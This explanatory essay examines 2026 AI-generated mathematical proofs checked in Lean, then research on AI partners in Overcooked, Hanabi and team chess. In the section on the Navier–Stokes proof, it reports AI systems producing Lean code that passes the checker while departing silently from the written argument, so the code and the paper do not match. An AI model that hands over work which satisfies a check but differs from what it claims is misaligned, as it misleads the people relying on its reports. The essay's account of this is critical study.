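A chess player can trust an engine's move even when the explanation for it is poor, because the engine wins. In the autumn of 2026, AI companies released proofs of famous problems, some with code that lets a computer check every step. Passing this check gives mathematicians firmer evidence than a winning record, because it shows that the theorem is true. But the check doesn't test whether the proof is short, clear or similar to what a person would write.

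### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check it. Leonardo de Moura began it at Microsoft as a tool for finding software bugs and released it as open source in 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). Its users have since built Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that new proofs can use.

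To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, someone might write the numbers as 2m and 2n and observe that 2m + 2n = 2(m + n). Lean's *kernel*, a small program that applies basic rules of logic, checks that each step follows from earlier ones or from theorems in the library. If they had written 2mn on the right by mistake, the kernel would have rejected the step. Lean has had bugs, so programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another.

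The kernel can't check whether a formal statement means what people think it means. Lean defines subtraction on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) so that taking a larger number from a smaller one gives zero, so the kernel will accept a proof that 3 − 5 = 0. A careless author could misstate a famous problem in a way that makes it easy to prove.

People therefore have to read the statement, which is usually far shorter than the proof. A list of problems from the American Institute of Mathematics states the Riemann hypothesis in one line, with "sorry", Lean's marker for a missing proof, where the proof should go. The line relies on a definition in Mathlib, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that produced that definition. On the leaderboard that Lean hosts for AI systems, people likewise review the problems and software checks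 the solutions.

The kernel also doesn't show why a theorem is true. It checks the step that contains the main idea in the same way as a step that rearranges a sum.

### Two versions of the Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of the seven Millennium Prize problems, one of which is whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that the solution to the equations breaks down after a finite time. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had found a case in which this happens. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that some 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours and that the computing cost roughly $6–10 million. Translating the result into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours, according to Mint's *Why are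 mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

The claim concerns a fluid pushed by a smooth outside force. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI solution for the Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy* (2026) notes that this qualifies for the prize but leaves other versions of the problem open, including the one in which no outside force acts on the fluid.

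The Lean code compiled without errors, and by late September mathematicians generally believed the theorem. They had much more trouble with the 166-page paper that came with it. It seemed natural to assume that the code at least confirmed the paper's argument, but Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the two and found that it does not. One discrepancy concerns these inequalities:

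Paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C × ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K × ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

Here F is a function, N⁻¹F is the solution of a differential equation with F as its input, and C and K are constants that may depend on m. The symbol ‖·‖ₘ stands for the largest value reached by a function or any of its derivatives up to order m. The Lean version is weaker because its right-hand side includes one more order of derivative, which may be much larger than the rest. In a later step about pressure, the code proves a different inequality by a different method.

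A simpler example from the same study shows how this can happen. The researchers gave ChatGPT a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and a false proof that factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that product is −1, while the original expression is 1. When they asked ChatGPT to write the argument in Lean, it used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted this valid proof, but the argument the researchers had submitted was still wrong.

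When an AI system translates a written argument into Lean and compiling is the only test of success, it revises its code until Lean accepts some proof of the theorem. The test doesn't check whether that proof follows the written argument. If the written argument contains a mistake, the system can pass only by departing from it.

Bastounis and his co-authors also argue that translating mathematical text faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which asks whether a given computer program will ever stop. No algorithm can solve that problem for every program. This rules out a translation method that works for every text, but people can still compare one paper with its code, although the work is slow. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that the team noticed the mismatch only after two weeks of detailed checking, and that OpenAI has confirmed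 it.

The study, still a preprint when Deutschlandfunk Nova described it, does not address whether the paper's own argument is right. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The theorem therefore remains well supported, but the written proof, which is the only version people can reasonably hope to read, needs the same review as any other paper.

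### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems and released the results it considered significant. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a major open question in theoretical computer science. OpenAI warned that results without a Lean version might contain errors.

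The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated the central argument of one and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays the company's statement that an internal audit found the error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

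Lean would have rejected a step with the wrong sign. But even with a Lean version, the manuscript might still have been wrong, because a model can fix an argument in the code without correcting the text.

In late November, Infobae reported that about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a leading advocate of formal checking, looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory. He considered only seven relevant and found that only one had formal verification.

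OpenAI has since released less about some of its claims. On 26 October it announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. It has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, so outsiders can't tell whether the proof is correct or whether anyone could follow it.

### The Riemann hypothesis

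Mathematicians can estimate how many prime numbers lie below a given limit. A standard formula predicts about 37.6 billion primes among the first trillion whole numbers and is off by only 38,262. If true, the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, would limit how far off such estimates can be, however high the count goes. The hypothesis is that all zeros of the *zeta function* (the inputs at which it equals zero) have a real part of exactly ½, apart from a well-understood family.

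On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He also claimed a proof of the generalised hypothesis, which extends the statement to a wider family of functions, and said he expected a further extension to follow. He published a four-page note and the proof in Lean, but no conventional paper. The code has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). Alpöge had also generated a prose version, but gave up on it after more than 250,000 pages.

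The Lean and Mathlib communities quickly confirmed the proof. On 21 November, they said they had "full confidence" in it and certified both its statement and its reasoning, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Lean Focused Research Organization, the non-profit that develops Lean, endorsed the statement.

Sutherland's published log of his own checks shows that every file compiled and that the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, so nobody had added the conclusion as an assumption. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) adds that the statement was identical to the one already in Mathlib, which rules out an easier problem under the same name. Two independently developed checkers accepted the whole proof, nanoda in about 28 minutes and con-leche in about three.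 con-leche comes with a formal proof that it can't accept an incorrect proof. According to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a further check of the complete proof with Lean's standard kernel was still running on 22 November.

Together these checks leave very little doubt that the theorem is true. They cover the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are closely related to the zeta function, but not for wider classes of L-functions. On 22 November, the Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved. According to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, the institute's rules allow it to consider a prize only after a solution has been published in a qualifying outlet, at least two years have passed since publication, and the solution has won general acceptance.

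How the proof works is much less clear. Alpöge started from a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's method relies on a technique from calculus that has no direct counterpart for whole numbers. Alpöge's proof replaces that technique with a long chain of *theta lifts*, which are transformations between objects that number theorists call automorphic forms. The chain has about √X links, where X is the size of the sum over primes that the proof has to control.

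Reports differ on how much of this idea came from Claude. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026) credits Claude with the chain, while Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* credits Alpöge with the chain and Claude with its length. Alpöge admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out and that his description of them "might make zero sense".

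### Length, poor writing and unfamiliar ideas

A proof may be hard to understand because it is long, badly written or based on unfamiliar ideas. Only the last would be evidence that the machine reasons very differently from people.

The length of the Riemann proof alone makes it impractical to read. At 20 pages a day, its 250,000 pages would take 34 years. Some of that length comes from formal code, which spells out steps that people leave out. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) calls the ratio of formal to human length the *de Bruijn factor*. If the factor here were 20, and a page held 40 lines, the 17 million lines would still correspond to about 22,000 pages of ordinary mathematics. So formal detail probably doesn't account for all of the length, and the argument itself must be very long in its present form.

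Machine proofs may also contain unnecessary material. In OpenAI's Navier–Stokes code, Bastounis and colleagues found a bound that the code proves but apparently never uses in the main theorem. A search that stops as soon as the checker accepts a proof doesn't go on to remove unneeded steps. Alpöge says his argument is "incredibly long at the moment", and nobody yet knows how far people could shorten it.

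The Navier–Stokes paper is a better case for separating writing from ideas, because it is 166 pages long and mathematicians often read papers of that length. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that it doesn't explain which parts are important, which are routine or how one idea leads to another. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University called it "a terribly written paper". He was well placed to recognise its ideas, since he and Alpöge had been working on closely related problems. Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* describes their broad approach as the same as the paper's.

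Buckmaster was just as harsh about a proof that AI had written for his own project. He and Alpöge verified it in Lean, but he called it the most horrendous proof he had seen and planned to rewrite it. He understood the approach, so the ideas can't have been his main obstacle.

That approach also uses a basic strategy that people had already found. Buckmaster says he and Alpöge built on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and he suspects that OpenAI learned of their direction before starting its own search. OpenAI denies using their prompts or proofs.

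The Riemann proof is the better candidate for alien thinking. Alpöge expects its long chain of theta lifts to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". But the proof adapts Stepanov's method, and specialists already study the transformations that make up the chain. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that much of what Alpöge has yet to master belongs to the theory of higher-rank automorphic forms. An expert in that field might follow steps that he can't. The novelty may lie in joining familiar tools in a longer chain than any person would attempt, which is closer to deep search in chess than to an unknown concept.

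OpenAI's model may have posed some of the problems in the October release itself. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspected this because they doubted anyone at OpenAI would have thought of problems that were so specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI didn't respond to a question about this, so it remains a guess.

The evidence so far suggests that the main obstacles are length and poor writing, but it can't rule out unfamiliar ideas in the Riemann proof. Shortening and rewriting the proof will make this clearer. If specialists find a version of a few hundred pages natural, most of the strangeness was in the presentation. The case for alien thinking will be stronger if a step still seems unmotivated after several good mathematicians have tried to explain it.

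### Understanding and digestion

Many mathematicians think an answer without an explanation misses the purpose of their work. James Maynard of Oxford, one of 25 winners of the Fields Medal who signed a statement criticising AI companies' "misaligned goals", told NPR that the point of the Navier–Stokes problem was always "the human understanding behind it" as well as the answer. Researchers hoped solving it would give them new tools for studying turbulence, but a theorem without an explanation doesn't supply them.

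Mathematicians can apply a result without knowing why it is true. Number theorists have proved many theorems on the condition that the generalised Riemann hypothesis holds, and those that relied on the version Alpöge proved no longer need the condition, even if nobody understands his proof. David Manderscheid, a mathematician at the University of Tennessee, goes too far in CNA's *From solving to 'digesting'* (2026) when he argues that mathematics loses its value if nobody knows why a result is true, because people then can't apply it. But mathematicians who know only that a proof is correct can't tell whether its method would solve a different problem, and a new method is often worth more to them than the theorem it first proved.

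Manderscheid also describes a more hopeful view from Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at UCLA. Tao wants mathematicians to give more credit for *digestion*, which means absorbing a proof, simplifying it and connecting it to what people already know. Under this view, PhD students who once had to solve a new problem might also have to explain a machine's solution to others. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has already released a draft explaining the mathematics in the Riemann proof, and Alpöge says he intends to write up the argument properly himself.

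There is some reason to think mathematicians can digest AI-generated proofs. In May, OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says this has already inspired further research, though that is the company's own assessment of a single result. Digesting hundreds of proofs at once is a different task. OpenAI's guide to the October manuscripts runs to about 40 pages, and Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even reading the summaries overwhelming.

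The critics and those who favour digestion agree on much of this and differ mainly over who should do the work. The Association for Human Mathematics called the October release a demonstration of power and asked mathematicians to stop collaborating with OpenAI. If companies publish faster than people can read, unpaid experts have to work out which results are important and which are correct.

### Earlier computer proofs

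Well before modern AI, mathematicians were accepting proofs that nobody could check by hand. The four-colour theorem states that any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring regions differ. In 1976, mathematicians reduced the problem to thousands of cases and wrote programs to check each one. Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* recounts how confidence grew gradually and became almost universal after others found a simpler proof, which still needed a computer.

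However, people had devised that reduction and could explain why checking the cases would settle the theorem. The computer did the repetitive work in their plan. In the Riemann proof, the machine also produced some of the plan, and the person who directed the work can't yet explain all of it.

Lean's earlier successes also began with proofs that people understood. In 2021, Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, asked Lean users to check a complicated proof of his own because he wanted to be sure it was correct. Readers of the Riemann proof are already sure that the theorem is true, but they still want an argument they can follow.

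Buzzard points out that large collaborations produce papers that no single author understands as a whole. Each author still understands a part and can answer questions about it. Mathematicians could divide up the Riemann proof in the same way, but they would first have to find sensible places to cut it.

### Science without a proof checker

Asimov Press expects similar trouble across science. Its essay on legibility warns that useful discoveries may become "stranded" in a mass of AI-generated output that no institution can interpret. The October manuscripts fit this description quite well, although the immediate problem is their number and quality rather than the essay's main concern, which is concepts that people lack.

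The essay also claims that people can't use a discovery unless they can interpret it. Its own example, the diabetes drug metformin, suggests otherwise. Doctors have prescribed metformin for decades without fully understanding how it works, because trials showed that it is effective. The essay responds that people developed the drug through a long chain of experiments they could follow, and that AI-made science might not include such a chain.

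To avoid leaving people with results they don't understand, the paper proposes new archives for AI findings and systems built to explain discoveries instead of making them. Mathematics would be a good place to try such systems, since Lean can already confirm that a theorem is true while people work on explaining it. Other sciences have no equivalent proof checker. A trial can show that a drug works, but it may take years and puts patients at risk. A laboratory with 700 drug candidates from an AI system could test only a few of them, and its scientists would need reasons they could follow to choose which.

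## Partners who have learned different conventions

Mathematicians can spend months working out what a proof means, but a partner has to respond during the task. In teamwork, systems can also seem strange because they have learned different conventions from their partners, not because they are better than people. A *convention* is an arbitrary but shared way of acting or signalling that works only if all partners use it, such as driving on the left. A car that has learned to drive on the left is therefore dangerous in France, whereas Move 37 was sound regardless of who was playing White.

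### One table, two games

Suppose two people walk towards each other in a corridor. Each can step to their own left or right. They pass if both step left or both step right, and bump into each other otherwise. The table gives the first walker's score.

| | Second walker steps left | Second walker steps right |
|---|---|---|
| First walker steps left | 1 | 0 |
| First walker steps right | 0 | 1 |

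If the two are partners, they share this score. An agent learning by self-play might begin by stepping left about half the time. If chance makes left slightly more common, stepping left also scores slightly better, because the agent's copy steps left more often too. Training soon settles on always stepping left, though another run might settle on right. Either agent scores 1 with its own copy. Two agents from separate runs score 1 if they learned the same side and 0 otherwise, and an agent that learned left always scores 0 with people who keep right.

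Now suppose the second walker is an opponent who wants a collision and loses whatever the first walker gains. This is a *two-player zero-sum game*. As with bluffing in Stratego, a predictable player soon gets caught, so the first walker's best strategy is to toss a coin, which gives an average score of 0.5 whatever the opponent does. Any such game with finitely many strategies has a value *v* and a strategy x\* for the first player such that

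u(x\*, y) ≥ v for every opposing strategy y

where u is the first player's expected result. The player can therefore meet a stranger with odd habits and still expect at least *v*.

The strategy x\* is half of an *equilibrium*, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. The partners' game also has equilibria, including "both left" and "both right", but a player using the first scores 0 with a player using the second. A player who tosses a coin is guaranteed to average 0.5 with any partner. Self-play gives up that guarantee because a player that always chooses the same side scores 1 with a copy of itself. Programs for real contests only approximate an equilibrium, so they can have blind spots, but they don't need to share their opponent's habits to play well.

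Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* that the other player's mistakes also have opposite effects in competitive and cooperative games. In their competitive example, an agent picks an option that should earn 3 points and gets 7 because its opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative version, the agent picks the option that could earn 8 points, but its partner makes a mistake and they get 1.

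### Five kitchens

Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks try to serve as many soups as they can. For each soup, they put three onions in a pot, wait for it to cook, and serve it in a dish. The researchers built five kitchens. In Cramped Room, players easily collide. In Asymmetric Advantages, each player is better placed for a different part of the job. Coordination Ring is a loop, so players have to settle which direction to walk. In Forced Coordination, neither player can serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, players do better by passing onions over a counter than by carrying them around it.

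One type of agent learned by self-play and another by playing within a small population of agents. To train the third type, the researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen and split the games into two groups. They trained a network to imitate the players in one group, then trained an agent to score well with that imitator as its partner. They tested all three types with a second imitator, which had learned from the other group.

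The self-play and population agents scored very well when paired with agents like themselves. They struggled to match even an agent that simply copied people when paired with the imitator. The agent trained with a human model scored much higher with the imitator. Imperfect human play lowers the score any partner could reach, but this doesn't explain the whole drop, because an agent trained with the test imitator itself scored far higher than the self-play agents.

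The pattern was weaker with real people. Sixty participants each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with a human model scored higher than the other two in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the rest. In some kitchens it also beat pairs of people. These results leave out 41 games, mostly ones in which people seemed to be testing the agent or getting in its way. With those games included, its lead over the self-play agent was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

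People probably narrowed the gap by adapting. In Cramped Room, self-play agents always carried the soup out by the same route, even when someone was standing in it, and people learned to move. Other habits were more disruptive. In Coordination Ring, the agents usually followed a convention that everyone walks in one direction, and they kept colliding with people until the people gave way. Neither direction around the ring is better, so people had nothing to learn from this convention. In Asymmetric Advantages, a self-play agent used only the top pot and stood waiting for soup from it while its partner filled the bottom one.

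### Hints in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see their partners' cards but not their own. They try to build five piles, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. A player can play a card, discard one or spend a token on a hint, which points out all of one partner's cards of a single colour or number. Three wrong plays end the game.

Because hints are scarce, good players use them to convey more than their literal meaning. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that learned to hint "red" or "yellow" to tell a partner that the newest card was safe to play. Any other colours would have worked as well, so no newcomer could guess the code. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) reports that learning agents from separate training runs scored only slightly above zero when they played together.

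Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, proposed a way to stop such codes from forming. In their simplest example, two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. A self-play agent settles on one of the nine, so it matches an independently trained partner one time in nine and scores 0.11 points on average. Both should pull the tenth lever, because it is the only one they can tell apart from the rest.

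Other-Play finds that answer by looking for the policy that maximises

average over φ of J(π¹, φ(π²))

where π¹ and π² are the two players' policies, J is their expected score together, and φ is a *relabelling*, a swap of names that leaves the game unchanged. Relabelling turns "pull lever 3" into "pull any of the nine", but leaves "pull the 0.9 lever" as it was.

In Hanabi, the colours are interchangeable, and *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) counts 120 ways to rearrange them. During training, each agent sees the colours in its own random arrangement. If one agent hints red to mean "play your newest card", its partner may see a blue hint, so a code that gives each colour its own meaning can't develop. The numbers aren't rearranged, because cards must be played in numerical order.

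Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods. Two of the methods also trained the agents to predict whether a card was safe to play or discard.

| Training | Score with itself | Score with others trained the same way |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with the extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

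All four methods look equally good if agents play only with themselves. Other-Play greatly improved agents' scores with strangers, with almost no drawback, though the extra task alone helped even more. Some codes remained under Other-Play, such as one agent's use of every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are arranged. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) extends Other-Play to equivalences beyond relabelling.

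Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with the best Other-Play agent, averaging 15.75 points, and one with a self-play agent, averaging 9.15. The same self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point, so success with unfamiliar machines doesn't guarantee success with people.

One reason may be that people do use labels. Hu and colleagues mention the puzzle of two friends who lose each other in New York and have to guess where to meet. A famous landmark is a good choice because both friends know it is famous. Other-Play deliberately ignores such shared associations, which leaves out much of what people rely on to coordinate with strangers.

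### Good scores and unhappy partners

In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) asked whether people would also like playing with the Other-Play agent. They compared it with SmartBot, a program that follows human-written rules. Twenty-nine participants played three games with each, without knowing which was which.

The scores did not differ significantly, although a study of this size could miss a modest difference. Participants still preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, felt they understood it better and thought it played Hanabi better. The 19 who considered themselves experienced rated Other-Play much lower than the ten novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same.

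Three people reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play, one short of perfect, but all three expressed the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them had scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot. Participants complained that Other-Play ignored their hints. "I gave him information and he just throws it away," one said. Some reported little mental effort with Other-Play because they had given up trying to cooperate with it.

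Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, and that they can't do this with an unpredictable partner. Other-Play also assumes that its partner was trained to play with strangers, whereas Hanabi players usually agree on conventions before a game and review them afterwards.

Siu, Peña and colleagues later looked for properties of an agent that make people like or dislike it as a partner (*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, 2025). They tested Hanabi agents without human players, measuring task performance and quantities from information theory and game theory, and compared the results with the preferences of 241 people. A measure that predicted those preferences would let developers screen agents before people play with them.

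### Training with varied partners

An agent can also learn to cope with different conventions by training with a variety of partners. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained 32 self-play agents separately in Overcooked so that they would develop different habits. The team kept three versions of each agent, from the start, middle and end of training, then trained a new agent to score well with all 96. These partners no longer learned, so only the new agent could adapt. The researchers call this method *Fictitious Co-Play*.

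Training with the unfinished versions, which stand in for less skilled partners, greatly improved the agent's results. Paired with a network that imitates people, the agent averaged 10.6 deliveries per game, while an agent trained only with finished partners averaged 4.7. Adding partners with different network designs did not improve the score further.

In a study with 114 people, teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups than teams with any other agent, including one trained with a human model as in the 2019 study. People also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent. It used both pots about equally, as people do, while the other agents strongly favoured one. Participants noticed differences in how the agents moved. One said that some partners seemed to know they had to go round, while others got "stuck" until the person moved.

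In the 2019 experiment, Carroll and colleagues considered whether their agent had benefited from its human model only because the model behaved less predictably than a self-play partner, and thought this unlikely. But Fictitious Co-Play did better with no human data, so varied practice may have mattered more than they believed, at least in this game.

Training an agent with varied partners helps only if their preferences include what the person wants. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes someone who dislikes onions and decides to make tomato soup. A Fictitious Co-Play agent, whose training partners had all pursued the highest score, added onions to the tomatoes and produced worthless soup. The paper proposes adding training partners with different tastes, even when those tastes lower the score.

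Later work tries to choose the variety of training partners more deliberately. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested four agents with 25 people in Coordination Ring. Only the paper's own method, CoMeDi, beat the average score people achieved with an expert human partner, and the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports that training with varied, suboptimal partners also helped in tests with 40 people. Human-agent teams still generally scored lower than teams of two agents, which the paper attributes to people's uneven experience of the game.

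### A common test for Hanabi partners

Researchers have found it hard to compare methods because each group recruits its own players. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built standard partners for Hanabi by imitating more than 100,000 human games and then improving the imitators through practice that kept them close to human play. Entrants to the challenge may train on only 3,079 of the human games and are scored over 1,000 games with these partners. Their scores are not comparable with those of Hu and colleagues, because three wrong plays reduce a game's score to zero in the challenge, whereas Hu and colleagues let players keep their points.

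One of the agents they tested was trained with *Off-Belief Learning*. At the first level, the agent learns to interpret its partner's past moves as if they had been chosen at random. A red hint then means only that certain cards are red, because a random player's hints follow no convention. At each later level, the agent interprets moves as if they came from an agent at the level below, so signals build up from literal meanings.

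| Agent | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning | 21.04 | not tested |
| Trained with a human model | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Self-play | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with conventions explained | 9.91 | 14.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | 14.38 |
| Imitation alone | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| Human-like partners with each other | 22.76 | 20.86 |

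The best two-player agent used no human games and came within two points of the human-like partners' score. Fictitious Co-Play, which had done very well in Overcooked, did poorly here. Strouse and colleagues had warned that a more complex game might need an unrealistically large population of partners. More human data would help, since an agent trained with a model of the full collection of human games scored 22.59 with two players.

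The challenge also measured how well each agent predicted people's moves, using average surprisal, the quantity from the reading-time studies. The agent trained only by imitation predicted best, with a surprisal of 0.86, but was the worst partner. The second-best partner, which was trained with a human model, had a surprisal of 10.82. Surprisal heavily penalises confident wrong predictions, which may exaggerate the contrast. Still, a good partner evidently doesn't have to choose the moves a person would, though it does have to respond well to the moves people make and give signals they can interpret.

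The human-like partners learned from one online community, whose members share written conventions. A high score therefore shows that an agent plays well with that community. Dizdarević and colleagues have not yet tested their artificial partners in games with real people.

### Language models as partners

Language models may have an advantage over self-play agents, because they learn from text that describes many human conventions and can read an explanation of a new one. DeepSeek-R1, a language model from January 2025, had no special training for Hanabi. Explaining the community's conventions to it raised its two-player score from 5.43 to 9.91, but at least half its games still ended with a score of zero. With three players, it did better than every other agent tested, but the explanation made almost no difference. These results come from only 100 games, and much stronger models have appeared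 since, so they are weak evidence of what language models can do now.

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) uses Hanabi and some much smaller games to isolate the problem of conventions. One of the smaller games, Tiny Hanabi, originally had a single best joint strategy that capable players could find separately. The researchers changed the payoffs to create two equally good conventions and a safe option with a lower payoff. As in the corridor, choosing a convention works only if the partner chooses the same one, while the safe option corresponds to the 0.9 lever. But in these games models play with other models, and two models that learned from similar text may share associations that a person doesn't.

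### Playing with people now

In two-player Hanabi between strangers, AI partners may already be better than human experts. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) compared two agents trained with human data against people who had each played for more than 500 hours. Both agents outscored these experts when paired with a wide range of strangers, who didn't know which partners were machines. The experts did clearly better than the agents when the partner was also an expert, though each group played few games. Many advanced players mostly team up with people they know and refine their conventions between games.

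Most experiments give an agent no such chance to build an understanding with its partner, because a person might play with it for only a minute in a kitchen or a few hands of cards. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) had 73 people play one short game with each of six kinds of agent, in one of two kitchens from the 2019 study. Participants also reported whether each agent adapted to them, got in their way or was frustrating, which a score alone would not have shown. People who work with the same system every day could explain what they want and correct misunderstandings, as Hanabi partners do after a game. That would help only if the system could change its habits in response, and Dizdarević and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents built to play with strangers struggled to adapt to new partners.

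## Partners of unequal skill

A chess player who copies an engine's move often can't continue from it, as with the move in an earlier section that needed five precise follow-ups. A few turns later, the engine still rates the position as winning, but the player doesn't know how to play it. Shared conventions wouldn't prevent this failure, because the player and the engine already have the same rules and goal, and the failure happens because the engine is far stronger.

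*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) calls a strong agent *skill-compatible* if a much weaker one can take over from it at any moment and still do well. The paper tests for this property in two kinds of team chess.

### Tag-team and hand-and-brain

In the tag-team game, each side has a strong player (the senior) and a weak one (the junior). Before every move, a coin toss decides which of them plays it, and they can't consult. If the senior sets up a brilliant but difficult continuation, there is a 50 per cent chance that the junior will have to play the next move. Hamade and colleagues compare this with a self-driving car that may have to hand control to its driver at short notice.

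People also play *hand and brain*, in which the stronger partner (the brain) names a type of piece and the weaker one (the hand) chooses the move. If the brain says "knight", the hand may make any legal knight move. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that as the brain he often passes over the best move for one that suits a weaker hand.

In the main tests, the weak partner on both sides was Maia 1100, which imitates players in roughly the bottom fifth on Lichess. The strong partner on the opposing side was Leela. The researchers limited Leela's search to save time, but estimate that it still played at about 3050 Elo, well above any person.

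### Three ways to allow for a weaker partner

Hamade and colleagues built three agents to replace Leela as the senior. The *tree agent* is Maia with search added, and it uses nothing from Leela. It uses Maia's probabilities and evaluations to decide which lines to explore, so it allows for the moves its junior is likely to make.

The *expector agent* calculates what will happen on average. In the tag-team game it takes five promising moves and simulates the next two turns for each, one by the opposing team and one by its own. Two coin tosses decide who plays those turns, so there are four equally likely cases. A short Leela search estimates the chance of winning in each case, and the agent picks the move with the highest average. Here is an invented example:

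| Who plays the next two turns | After move A | After move B |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing senior, own senior | 62% | 58% |
| Opposing junior, own senior | 70% | 64% |
| Opposing senior, own junior | 30% | 50% |
| Opposing junior, own junior | 38% | 56% |
| Average | 50% | 57% |

Leela would choose A because it plans as if strong players will make every move. The expector chooses B, which is slightly worse with a senior in charge but much better with a junior. In hand and brain, the expector averages the value of the moves Maia might make with each type of piece and names the type with the highest average.

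The *attuned agent* began as a copy of Leela. The researchers trained it further on games between teams of Leela and Maia, so that its evaluations would account for Maia's likely mistakes.

### Weaker engines in stronger teams

Each agent partnered Maia 1100 against a team of Leela and Maia 1100. The figures are the share of points won, so 50 per cent means the teams were equal.

| Senior partner | Tag-team against Leela's team | Hand and brain against Leela's team | Ordinary chess against Leela |
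|---|---|---|---|
| Tree agent | 56.5% | 60% | 0.5% |
| Expector agent | 66.5% | about 56% | 14% |
| Attuned agent | 55% | about 55% | 12.5% |
| Maia 1100 | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

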